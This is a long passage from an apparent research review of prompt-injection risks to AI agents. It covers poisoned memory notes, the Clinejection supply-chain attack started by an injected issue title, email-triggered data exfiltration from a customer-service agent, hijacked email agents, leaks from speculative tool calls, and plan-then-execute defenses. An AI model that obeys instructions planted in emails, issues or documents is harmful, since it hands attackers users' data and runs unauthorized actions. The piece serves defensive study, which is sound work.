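Suppose an email that appears to come from the supplier in the invoice example says that the supplier's bank account has changed. If the user asks, "Has the supplier changed its account?", the assistant can answer that an email received on Tuesday says so. The user can then open the email and notice the sender's odd address, or call the supplier.

Suppose a heartbeat reads the email while the user is away. At first the whole email, including the sender's address, is in the context window, although nothing there clearly separates it from what the user has said. That evening the user tells the agent to save everything important. The agent writes a short note with the supplier's name and the new account number, because memory files are meant for short factual notes. The note omits the sender's address and the date.

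OpenClaw loads that file at the start of later sessions, together with the user's instructions and facts about the user. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to prepare the payment. In the model's context, the account number now looks the same as something the user provided. The user sees the number in a finished payment form, without the email that might have raised suspicion, and may not remember that the old number was different.

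Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering" and compare it with findings about human memory. People often remember a claim but not where they heard it, and psychologists have known since the 1950s that a message from an unreliable source can keep persuading people after they have forgotten the source. The comparison is limited because people can't choose to remember a source, while a program could automatically attach the sender and date to every note. This is one reason the researchers propose source labels. They also propose separate sessions for background work.

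### Why a false claim is enough

Defenders against ordinary prompt injection can look for a command in the text or an action that doesn't fit the user's request, but a false claim involves neither. Sentences like "We tested version 3.2.1 and it works" are common on technical forums, and agents are supposed to learn from them.

The later action also looks right. The user asks which version to install, and the agent recommends one. A check that compares the agent's action with the user's request would approve the recommendation because it answers the question, even though it is based on false information. Gibney's forged message worked similarly. In the simplest version, the message contained no command, and the summarizer wrote a summary as asked, but with the wrong amount.

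Checking the facts is a better defense, though an incomplete one. When the agents could search the web in the second test, the share of misled answers after the most explicit request fell from 76% to 42%. The share fell from 73% to 20% in finance, but only from 80% to 60% in software, even though public security notices listed the flaws. An agent with a search tool may not use it, and has little reason to check information it already appears to have.

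In the first test, where the post was still in the session, search barely changed the average, which went from 47% to 44%, and the bold agent stayed at 61%. The agent's personality mattered much more. This is awkward for designers, because users may prefer an assistant that is cheerful and quick to act, and those agents were among the easiest to mislead.

### A partial repair

All of these results come from the version of OpenClaw released on 24 January 2026. On 16 February, after the experiments, someone proposed in the project's public issue tracker removing heartbeats that ended with nothing to report from the session record. Zhang and colleagues write that a later update introduced this change.

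The change should help with the most hidden cases, in which an agent reads a feed, says nothing to its user and keeps the contents in its context. It does not help if the agent finds something worth reporting, because that run stays in the session. An attacker could exploit this by making a false claim seem important. The researchers consider the shared session the underlying problem and think the change addresses only one of its effects. They did not repeat their tests on the newer version, so 61%, 91% and 76% can't be taken as the risk that an OpenClaw user faces today.

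### Memory changed by a click

Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories, but the known attempts begin with a user's click. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A website offers a button labeled "Summarize with AI" that links to the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations.

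Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies over 60 days while reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. The companies were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Some had used free tools that add these buttons to a website and are advertised as a way to get cited by AI. The practice is therefore more marketing than hacking, although criminals could use the same method.

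This is a forged request, like SearchLeak, although here the visitor does want part of the prompt carried out. The assistant does no background reading. All 50 prompts Microsoft collected relied on links, but Microsoft notes that instructions hidden in emails and documents can also alter an assistant's memory. That could happen without a request if the assistant processed them automatically.

Microsoft observed attempts but not their results, and its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior others had reported in Copilot.

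The two routes into memory leave different evidence. The links contain the prompt in their address, so Microsoft could publish queries that search a company's mail and chat for links to AI assistants with words such as "remember" and "trusted source". A user can also open Copilot's list of saved memories and may recognize a company that doesn't belong there. A forum post that recommends the wrong version of a program contains no such words. If an agent has turned it into a one-line note, a user reading the memory file could spot the problem only if they knew the version was flawed.

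## Agents started by incoming messages

Some organizations let any incoming message start an AI agent. An agent with tools can do harm directly, whereas a false summary or memory note does harm only when someone relies on it. The best-documented real case is Clinejection, an attack on the maker of Cline, an open-source coding assistant that then had about five million installations. The attack began with the title of a bug report and ended with about 4,000 downloads of a software package that Cline had not authorized.

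### From a bug report to a command

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to their public GitHub repository to save themselves work by analyzing and answering new issues. Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. It could search the web, read and change files, and run any command on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job, although sorting bug reports requires little of this access.

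The software copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, next to the developers' own instructions. Khan, a security researcher, found that someone could write a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package seemed to come from Cline, because GitHub lets people reach a modified copy of a project through the original project's address.

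npm, the standard installer for JavaScript software, runs any setup script that a package includes, so installing the package gave an attacker control before the model could inspect the code. Khan tested this on a separate copy of the repository, and the agent ran the planted code every time.

The model's only mistake was to follow an instruction in a title. Ordinary software carried out every later step.

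### From a shared cache to the publishing tokens

The hijacked machine had little worth stealing. Its GitHub permissions only allowed reading the code and editing issues, and the one secret directly within reach was a key for using Anthropic's models. But Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the agent's workflow shared a cache with the workflow that released a test version of Cline every night. The cache stored the outside packages Cline's software needs, so the release workflow didn't have to download them each time. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can write to the cache, even if it doesn't need to.

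An attacker can't overwrite a file in the cache but can cause GitHub to delete it. Once a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the files that have gone unused the longest. It did this once a day until November 2025 but now does it immediately. An attacker could therefore use a single run of the agent to fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine packages, and store altered ones under the same names. Khan had earlier released a free tool that automates this.

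At about 2:00 UTC, the nightly workflow would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code. The workflow held three publishing tokens, which are credentials for releasing new versions of software. Two were for marketplaces that distribute Cline as a code editor extension, and the third was for npm, which distributes its command-line version. Cline used the tokens for test releases, but they also worked for real ones. The marketplaces tie each token to a publisher and npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

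### Eight hours on npm

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up by email and with a direct message to the chief executive, but received only a ticket number in reply. After Khan published the findings on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. It replaced both marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. Cline says it checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens.

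The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every token.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later because it came from a user account instead of Cline's automated process. Cline replaced the release with a clean version almost eight hours after it appeared.

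The figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from Likhith and is roughly what the package normally gets in eight hours. In a report included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the security company Socket puts the package's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Automated build systems probably made some of the 4,000 downloads, so the number of people affected may be lower.

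OpenClaw is legitimate software, but nobody who updated Cline had asked for it. Likhith considers it dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands, read files and keep running after the user removes Cline. The article also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the altered package installed the latest version, which should have included the fix. Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed.

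Official records differ on how serious this was. GitHub's advisory rates it as low severity, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the package as malicious code. The low rating fits what the package did but not what the attacker could have done with the same access. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that the marketplace tokens could have delivered harmful code to millions of developers whose editors update automatically. Cline's audit found no unauthorized releases on either marketplace.

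### When the attacker got in

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attack had started before Khan's article came out. The altered package appeared eight days after the article, which makes it look as though someone copied the attack from it, and Snyk describes the events in that order.

Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue that someone had opened in Cline's repository at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The issue's title used Khan's method. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the repository, and Bargury concludes that the attacker found it there. The account that opened the issue had a name closely resembling one of GitHub's own. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account's owner closed it and changed the title to "user error".

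Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the moment the issue appeared. If the attacker went through the cache, the theft must have happened later, because that day's nightly release had already run at about 2:00 UTC and the next was 22 hours away. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, with a trace typical of the cache tool. When Cline wrote to Khan, it treated the whole period from 21 December to 9 February as possible exposure.

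These accounts are consistent if the attacker first hijacked the agent on 28 January and took the tokens between 29 January and 3 February. The evidence is strong but incomplete, because Bargury could not recover the scripts the attacker ran, and Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in without ruling out others.

Khan's article did not give this attacker the idea, and it led Cline to close the hole within half an hour. The attacker probably got the idea from Khan's public test copy, at a time when Cline had already had his private report for almost four weeks.

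### What the agent contributed

The agent let a stranger run commands on one of Cline's build machines by opening an issue, which would otherwise only have put text on a web page.

The rest of the damage came from ordinary faults. The release workflow used a cache that less protected workflows could write to, tokens meant for publishing test versions could also publish real releases, nobody dealt with Khan's report, and someone deleted the wrong token. Cline may not have needed the surviving token. Likhith writes that Cline's earlier npm releases already used a newer method that proves which automated process built them, although Snyk says Cline switched to it after the attack.

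Attackers also break into build systems that don't use AI. According to Bargury, the same account had targeted a test project at the software company New Relic a day earlier. It hid a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of changes to the code), and the workflow passed that name to the command line. Snyk compares Clinejection to the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, an AI software project, in which a badly configured workflow let outsiders insert code and publish malicious packages.

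Programmers can stop the branch-name attack by making the workflow treat the name purely as data, but nobody can yet do the same for an issue title that a language model has to read. The practical remedy is to limit what the model can do after reading it. Khan recommends taking away the agent's ability to run commands or edit files.

Cline had limited the agent's GitHub permissions, much as GitHub's guides advise. Those permissions did not cover the cache, which any command on the machine could reach. If an agent can run commands, a list of its permissions can therefore make it look safer than it is.

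The attacker's motive is unclear. Bargury thinks it was someone looking for security flaws to earn rewards, since the added software was harmless in itself. Other projects besides Cline were also at risk. Khan notes that another security company, Aikido, had already published research describing the same mistake.

### A customer-service agent that answered strangers

By design, anyone can post an issue on a public project or write to a customer-service mailbox. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build agents for such mailboxes without programming. Microsoft promoted it with a customer-service agent, made by the consulting firm McKinsey, that started whenever an email arrived. In 2025 the security company Zenity built a simplified replica of that agent and attacked it by email.

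In the attack that Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes, the attacker first got the agent to reveal the names of its data files and tools. The attacker then asked in another email for the contents of a file about customer accounts, and the agent sent back the whole file within seconds. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that an agent could send about 100 rows at a time. Finally, the attacker had the agent use its connection to Salesforce, a customer database, and received dozens of complete records, as many as fit in one email.

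Unlike EchoLeak, this attack needed no trick to get the data out, because the agent could send it in a reply. The agent had access to every customer's records and could write to anyone who wrote to it. It retrieved the records and replied without an employee opening or approving anything.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, paid an $8,000 reward and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity's attack emails then stopped working, but its tests suggest that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for hostile instructions. Zenity expects other wordings to get through, as they later did with Microsoft 365 Copilot in ReLeak. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is generally suspicious of security companies' dramatic reports but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did.

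Zenity advises companies to specify which addresses can start an agent. This suits an agent that serves a company's own staff, but a customer-service agent has to answer people whose addresses the company may not know yet. A customer-service agent would be safer if it could look up only the sender's records.

It is unclear how many companies are exposed. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of a 2025 conference talk on these attacks, mentions more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that could be found on the internet, but doesn't say how many start when a stranger sends an email.

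### Tickets that wait for an employee

The same talk included two similar help-desk attacks that start differently. The first targets companies with mailboxes that automatically turn each email into a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. An attacker could send a hostile email to such a mailbox. When a developer later asked the coding assistant Cursor to look at Jira tickets, the text in the ticket made Cursor collect passwords and keys from the developer's computer and send them out.

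The other attack used web forms that create customer cases in Salesforce. When a sales representative asked Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases, a case the attacker had submitted made Einstein replace customers' email addresses with ones the attacker controlled. Messages from the representative's company to those customers would then have gone through the attacker.

*Pwn the Enterprise* labels both attacks zero-click, like the one on the customer-service agent. But in these two, the message started only ordinary code that filed a ticket or case. The model ran later, when an employee asked it to. The delay gives the company some time to find the hostile text, and the employee's request gives a safety check something to compare the assistant's actions with. For example, the check could flag an assistant that starts changing hundreds of addresses when the employee only asked about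 open cases.

### Tests on 63 email agents

The largest study of email agents is *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which the researchers extended in 2026. In its attack, a hostile email imitates a technical message from the mail system, such as a warning that the mailbox is full. The email presents the harmful action as the repair rather than telling the agent to abandon its task. An agent that treats the email as genuine may delete or forward messages as a necessary step in finishing the user's task.

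In a controlled test, the researchers combined six models with four common toolkits for building agents. They tried to make the agents forward private mail, send phishing emails, mislead the user, or clutter or empty the mailbox. The attacks worked in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%). They worked least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%).

Older attacks that simply tell the agent to do something else succeeded in only 4.6% to 8.1% of trials on the same agents. Resistance to familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist one designed for its particular job. The fake technical message contributed most to the newer attack's success. Without it, the success rate fell to 23%, compared with 40% when the researchers kept the message but removed the explanation of why the harmful action was needed.

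Wu and colleagues then tested 63 real email applications, most of them well-known open-source projects, using their own accounts and invented billing records. They kept sending emails until one worked, and in this way hijacked every application with every model they tried. With Gmail accounts, hijacking all 378 combinations of application and model took 696 emails, a success rate of 54% per email. If attempts were independent, at least one of three emails would succeed about 90% of the time.

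The study does not break down its results by trigger, so it does not show how many of these runs began without a user's request. In its example logs for stolen mail and misleading answers, the user first asks the agent to check or summarize the latest email. The researchers describe 57 of the 63 applications (90.5%) as "fully automated", but they mean that the application doesn't ask for confirmation before each action. Such an application may still wait for a user's request before it reads anything. The results show how easily a hostile email can hijack these agents once they read it, but not how often they would read it without being asked.

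In tests of defenses, warnings in the prompt and separate models that looked for hostile text barely helped. Two defenses that check the agent's behavior against the user's task did better, reducing the attack success rate to 37.5% and 26.7%. But if an incoming email had started the agent, neither of these two defenses would have a specific request to check against.

The researchers' own defense queries the mail server to check whether the mailbox is really full, then checks whether the proposed action fits the task. It stopped all 480 attacks. The server check works just as well without a user, which makes it attractive for agents that run unattended. But the researchers designed it to catch false claims that a mailbox is full. Checking the mailbox could not reveal that a manager's message approving a payment was forged.

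The researchers notified 67 toolkit and application makers of the risk. Twenty-two acknowledged it, but the flaws given official catalogue numbers had still not been fixed when the revised study appeared.

### Who can start a run, and who sees it

Among these cases, only Clinejection is known to have caused harm outside a test.

| Case | What starts the agent | What the agent can reach | Outcome |
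|---|---|---|---|
| Clinejection | An issue from anyone | Commands on a build machine | Real attack; about 4,000 downloads of an unauthorized package |
| Zenity's customer-service agent | An email from anyone | Customer records | Demonstration on a replica |
| Jira and Cursor | A developer's request | Keys on the developer's computer | Demonstration |
| Salesforce Einstein | A sales representative's request | Customers' contact details | Demonstration |
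| Wu and colleagues' email agents | A user's request in the example logs; otherwise not specified | A test mailbox | Demonstration |

In both Clinejection and Zenity's demonstration, anyone could start the agent, which then worked with its owner's permissions. For example, a stranger without access to a company's customer database can write to an agent that has access.

Anyone who can start an agent can do so repeatedly. The account that attacked Cline opened and closed several more test issues over the following days, and each could start a new run. By contrast, an attacker who fails against a person's private assistant has to wait for that person's next question and may never learn what went wrong. Zenity's agent answered by email, so the attacker could use each reply to improve the next message. Zenity did this by asking about files and tools before asking for data.

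Nobody was watching while this happened. The first known hostile issue was open under its original title for about five minutes, and Cline removed the agent 12 days later, only after Khan's article. Khan, an outsider, was also the one who noticed the strange failures in the nightly releases, while checking Cline's public build records.

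## Tool calls made on a guess about the next request

In Clinejection, a stranger's bug report started the agent. A prediction can also start an agent. In a speculative tool call, a system calls a tool because it predicts that the user or the agent will need the result. For example, an assistant might fetch the documents for a ten o'clock meeting before the user asks about them. If the prediction is wrong, the system throws the result away, but that does not undo the call.

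### How guessing saves time

An agent normally has to wait for each tool's result before it can choose the next step. *Act While Thinking* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that running tools took an average of 60% of total time in coding tasks, 50% in online research and 36% in scientific work.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a general way to use the waiting time. While a slow model or an outside service works on the current step, a faster model guesses the answer. The system immediately starts the call that would come next if the guess were right. When the real answer arrives, the system checks whether it leads to the same call. If it does, that call is already running or finished. If not, the system discards the early result and carries on as usual. The researchers call the method "lossless" because the final outcome should be the same as without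 guessing.

In one test, two copies of GPT-5 played chess against each other. While one player considered its move, a quicker setting of the same model guessed three likely moves, and the other player began working on a reply to each. One of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time on average.

The researchers also calculated how much time the method could save. Under simplified assumptions, and if guessing takes almost no time, the saving in a long task approaches *p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the probability that a guess is right. The saving is a third when *p* is 50% and a half when every guess is right. It can't exceed a half because the system looks only one step ahead, so at best it runs the calls in pairs. For the chess games, the formula gives a maximum of about 35%. The measured saving was smaller, partly because some correct guesses led to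 positions that needed little thought.

### Guessing what the user will ask

Ye and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated online shop. While a customer was still typing, the system guessed the message and made tool calls to look up what it would need to answer, such as the details of an order. This is pre-request processing, because the lookup happens before the customer has asked about the order. Between 22% and 38% of these calls were right, depending on the models used for guessing. The faster models needed two or three seconds to guess, while a customer needed about 30 seconds to type a message.

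A model can also prepare by thinking instead of calling tools. In *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025), a model studies material before anyone asks about it and writes down conclusions that may be useful later. The researchers tested this by splitting math problems into background and a question. With notes on the background, models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that computation while the user waits costs ten times as much as computation in advance. The method helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background.

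No step discards these notes, so the model receives them whatever the user asks. A false claim in the material could therefore affect an answer in the same way as a false note in OpenClaw's memory. The math tests did not cover this risk because nobody had planted anything in the problems.

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, ProAct, that also searches. After each exchange, it predicts what the user will need next, looks for missing information and stores what it finds. In 200 scripted conversations, ProAct reduced the average number of turns needed to cover everything essential from 8.1 to 6.9. It anticipated 703 of 1,572 predictable needs and used about 112,000 extra tokens per conversation. A version that searched in the background without predicting anything used about 70,000 extra tokens and reduced the number of turns by less than 1%, so the benefit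 came from the predictions. But the researchers had written the conversations so that many later questions followed from earlier ones, and real users may be harder to predict. Findings from a wrong guess can also remain in ProAct's memory.

### Guessing the agent's next step

Other systems guess within a task the user has already requested. This produces unwanted calls in the same way, although it is not pre-request processing.

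PASTE, a system built by Sui and colleagues, uses patterns in the records of earlier tasks to guess an agent's next tool call. For example, agents often open one of the top results after a web search, so PASTE starts downloading likely pages while the model is still working. Its top guess was right in at most 27.8% of cases, but it ran many guesses at once and had the right call under way up to 93.8% of the time. The paper's headline figure, a 48.5% reduction in completion time, is the best case. On average, agents ran 1.25 and 1.32 times as fast as with two older systems, or roughly 20% and 24% less time.

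Newer designs don't use a separate predictor. *SPORK* (2026) has the agent's own model name its next tool near the start of its reasoning, and *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains a model to predict its own calls.

Voice assistants fall between the two kinds of guessing, because they can start work while the user is still making a request. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made agents built on large commercial models 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. The end of a sentence can change its meaning, as in "Cancel my order, or actually, just the shoes." The system therefore runs only read-only tools early. It prepares calls that would change something but holds them until the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its plan.

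### The cost of wrong guesses

Suppose an assistant makes 40 predictions a day, makes one tool call for each, and half of the predictions are right. It then makes 20 unwanted calls a day, or 7,300 a year. At the accuracy Ye and colleagues measured in the online shop, 25 to 31 of the 40 calls would be unwanted.

Making several guesses at once raises the chance that one is right, but also increases the number of unnecessary calls. If a system makes a call for each of *k* different guesses on *n* occasions, and one guess is right with probability *p*, it makes *n*(*k* − *p*) unnecessary calls on average. With three guesses and the 54.7% success rate from the chess test, about 98 of the 120 calls made over 40 occasions would be unnecessary.

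Each call may cost money or count toward a limit on the user's calls. A system can waste fewer calls by acting only on guesses it is fairly sure of. In the chess test, acting only on guesses with an estimated chance above 50% of being right added the least cost and saved more time than always acting on one or two guesses.

### What remains after the system discards a result

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, studied what unwanted calls reveal. In their opening example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenant law, which it needs, but it also guesses at later questions and searches for available apartments and interest rates on personal loans. The answer uses only the first search, but the services that received the other two have already recorded that someone may be moving out and short of money, though the user said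 neither.

The researchers call these abandoned calls ghost tool calls. When a live model did the guessing, between 82% and 89% of the speculative calls were ghosts. A call can reveal information through its search terms, destination, timing or size. Once an outside service has received a call, the agent's software can't take it back.

To measure the leak, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 only what the outside services would see and had it pick the user's sensitive topic from a list. In 30 tasks where the necessary calls were fixed in advance, it picked correctly 44% of the time without speculation and 97% of the time with speculation. Allowing only read-only tools, as Hooper and colleagues do, left the figure at 97%, as did using a list of approved tools or cleaning the records afterwards.

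The effect was smaller when a live model planned the calls, with correct guesses rising from 34% to 49%. In a larger test with 150 tasks and 150 possible topics, they rose only from 8.0% to 10.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Speculative calls can clearly reveal a user's concerns, but how much they add depends heavily on the task and on what the necessary calls already reveal.

Changing the call before it was sent out worked much better. In the 30 tasks with a live model, rewriting sensitive search terms in general language reduced correct guesses to 4%, and sending the call to a local substitute reduced them to zero. Both methods kept most of the time savings. In a test with several tools, speculation saved 12.3% of the time without protection, 11.3% with rewriting and 9.6% with local substitutes. The weak point is identifying which calls are sensitive, since the prototype's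 automatic labels for search terms and other arguments matched a stronger model's only 31% of the time.

Processors have a similar problem. They also run instructions early, based on a guess, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. Ye and colleagues took their idea from this technique. Spectre, a family of attacks made public in 2018, recovers secrets from traces the discarded work leaves in the processor's cache.

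### When a stranger influences the guess

Mohammadi and colleagues tested what an honest-but-curious service could learn. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an attacker can steer speculative calls with planted instructions, so the size of that risk is unknown.

Tool calls made on a guess probably carry some risk. Sui and colleagues found that in web tasks, 95% of the addresses an agent visited came word for word from the preceding search results, which outsiders can influence. If ordinary code copies an address from a hostile page or email and fetches it, the attacker learns that someone's assistant has processed the text. The copied address contains none of the user's private data, but a model that has read both the hostile text and the user's files could write a call that includes confidential information in the address.

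The system might later reject that call as a wrong guess and discard the reply, but the attacker would already have the data. Even if the guess matches the agent's real choice, the call may still be unsafe, because the same hostile email may have influenced both.

Sui and colleagues checked for side effects. Among more than 20,000 speculative actions, PASTE found 602 that might have changed something and stopped them from taking effect. Every task ended with the same result as without speculation. This is good evidence that wrong guesses did not disrupt the agent's work, but it doesn't show whether they leaked data, because fetching a page with private data in its address can leak that data without changing the task's result.

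### Why "read-only" is not enough

Ye and colleagues assume that unused calls have no visible side effects, or that the system can reverse them, and say that web searches and email lookups usually meet this condition. But a web search discloses the search terms, and an email lookup can change the mailbox. With IMAP, a standard way for programs to read mail, downloading a message's text normally marks it as read unless the program requests otherwise. After a wrong guess, the user may overlook a message that no longer appears as new.

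The best-known precedent is Google Web Accelerator, a program from 2005 that fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Users of Backpack, an online organizer made by the company 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. According to Jason Fried of 37signals, quoted in Freitag (2005), the accelerator had followed links labeled "delete" and ignored the "Are you sure?" confirmation messages. Users also complained about deleted accounts, according to eWeek, and 37signals blocked the program. Google said it would contact the affected sites and work on a fix.

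Google could defend the accelerator by citing the HTTP standard, which governs how browsers and websites communicate. Browsers follow ordinary links with the GET method, which the standard calls "safe", meaning that the request is only to read something. A site should use another method, such as POST or DELETE, for a deletion, so by this rule the websites were at fault. In *Breaking the Web We Have*, Bicking objected that websites did not follow this rule in practice, and agreed with Willison, who explained EchoLeak two decades later, that "shouldn't" does not mean "can't". Bicking noted that a later version of the accelerator skipped addresses containing a question mark, which avoided many risky links but not all of them.

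Both sides had a point, but the standard's definition did little to help people who had lost pages. "Safe" describes what the browser requests, and the server may do more. Even a proper GET request usually adds a log entry, and one that follows an advertising link may cost the advertiser money. Google (2005) also warned on the accelerator's privacy page that addresses sent to its servers might contain personal information.

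A "read-only" label on an agent's tool is only the developer's description of it. If the label is missing, the system's default determines how the tool is treated. PASTE's example policy forbids early calls unless an operator has allowed the tool. *SPECMEM* (2026) describes delaying tools that someone has declared unsafe, which gives no protection if the declaration is missing. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can reverse changes to files, and excludes effects that it can't isolate. A sandbox can't retrieve a search query that has already reached another company's server.

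### Link previews

Chat applications make a small guess about the next request whenever they show a link preview. Software has to fetch the page to get its title and picture before the recipient decides whether to open it. If the recipient's device fetches the page, the site's operator can see the device's network address and roughly when the message arrived. If the chat company's server fetches it, the recipient's address stays hidden, but the site still receives everything in the link. Fetching a single-use sign-in link can also use it up.

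Previews therefore let a hijacked agent send data out without a click, much as EchoLeak did through Teams' preview service. The agent only has to post a link with private data in its address. The sender's device can instead create the preview and send it with the message, so the recipient's device doesn't have to contact the site, but this doesn't help if the sender is the hijacked agent.

### When a wrong guess does no harm

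A tool call made on a wrong guess is harmless as long as it has no lasting effects and discloses nothing to outsiders. Lasting effects include changed records, charges, messages marked as read and notes left in memory.

Whether a call meets these conditions can depend on its arguments, the details that the system passes to the tool. For example, a tool that opens documents may be harmless when given a file on the user's computer but not when given a web address. The third condition is that untrusted content must not influence the arguments, because an attacker who can influence them will choose ones that cause an effect or a disclosure. This condition matters less for a tool that cannot change anything or contact anyone, whatever its arguments.

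The table applies the conditions to calls an assistant might make before the ten o'clock meeting.

| Speculative call | Lasting effect | Disclosure to outsiders | Influence of untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a local file that the user attached to the meeting | None | None | None |
| Search local mail for words from a stranger's invitation | None | None | The stranger supplies the search terms |
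| Search the web for a client's name that the user typed | None for the user | The search service sees the name | None |
| Look up the client in a paid outside database | A charge | The database company sees the name | None |
| Fetch a link in a stranger's invitation | Possible | The site sees the request | The stranger chooses the address |

Only opening the local file meets all three conditions. Searching local mail is borderline. It is harmless if the system discards the results before a model reads them, but if the results stay in the context window, the stranger has influenced which private emails the model sees.

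When a call fails one of the conditions, the system can still save some time by preparing for the call without making it. PASTE sometimes only starts the software that a tool needs, and Hooper and colleagues' agent works out a call in advance but doesn't carry it out. For the meeting, an assistant could decide in advance which outside documents it would need and fetch them only if the user asks. The user would have to wait for the download, but the assistant wouldn't reveal to any outside site a question that the user never asked.

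## Designs that wait for the user's request

An assistant that fetches a meeting's documents only when the user asks loses a little time but avoids an unwanted tool call. Designers can apply the same restraint, called deferral, to everything a language model reads. Under weak deferral, no model reasons over untrusted content until the user makes a request. Software can still store, decode and index incoming mail, because word and vector indexes need no model reasoning. Under strong deferral, the assistant also makes its plan from the request alone, before any model reads the content. An email can then supply values, such as a date or an amount, but it can't add steps to the plan.

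Weak deferral stops a stranger from starting a run, but the stranger's email can still hijack a run that the user starts. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes attacks in which Copilot retrieved the hostile email only when an employee made a legitimate request, but still leaked data.

### One question, three assistants

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can search and send email, "What is the total of this month's invoices?" The mailbox holds four genuine invoices, for €1,200, €850, €2,400 and €650, so the right answer is €5,100. A fifth email, from a stranger, looks like an invoice for €9,000 and contains a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to an outside address.

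An eager assistant runs a model on the fifth email when it arrives, perhaps days before the user asks about the invoices. If the model follows the instruction in that email, the attacker gains access to the mailbox even if the user never asks. The model might also store a false note, for example that the other four invoices were canceled, which would make any later total wrong.

With weak deferral, the email stays unread until the user asks. The search then has to return it, and does because it resembles an invoice. The model reads all five emails in one context window and can also send mail, so the attacker's email may cause it to forward the mailbox, leave out genuine invoices or report a total chosen by the attacker. A safety check can at least compare the model's actions with the user's request to add up invoices, which doesn't require sending anything.

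With strong deferral, a planning model that has seen only the user's question writes the steps. The assistant searches this month's mail, and a second model without tools examines each email separately and returns whether it is an invoice and for how much. Ordinary code adds up the amounts. No step sends mail, so the instruction to forward the mailbox has no effect. The attacker can still make the hostile email look like an invoice, in which case the assistant gives the user a false total of €14,100.

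| What the hostile email can change | Eager assistant | Weak deferral | Strong deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the attack | On arrival | After the question | After the question |
| Steps the assistant takes | Any that its tools allow | Any that its tools allow | None |
| The other invoices' amounts | Yes, through stored notes | Yes | No |
| Its own entry in the total | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other amounts are safe only because the second model sees one email at a time. If it received all five together, the stranger's text could alter every figure. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call processing each email separately "map-reduce" and illustrate it with an agent that collects invoices for an accounting department. They point out that an attacker who tricks the reader into accepting a fake invoice achieves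 no more than an actual invoice in its place would have. Similarly, a bogus bill can distort the assistant's total, just as it can mislead a person who adds up the figures by hand. The assistant can help by listing the five senders and amounts next to the sum.

### Making the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that could harm the user or the system. Of the patterns that use strong deferral, plan-then-execute is the simplest. If a user says, "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the agent commits to two tool calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that emails John Doe. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, though it can still rewrite the whole message that John Doe receives.

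Because the plan exists before anything runs, software can also inspect it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends checking the finished plan against fixed security rules, such as limits on which information may go where, and then allowing no changes to it.

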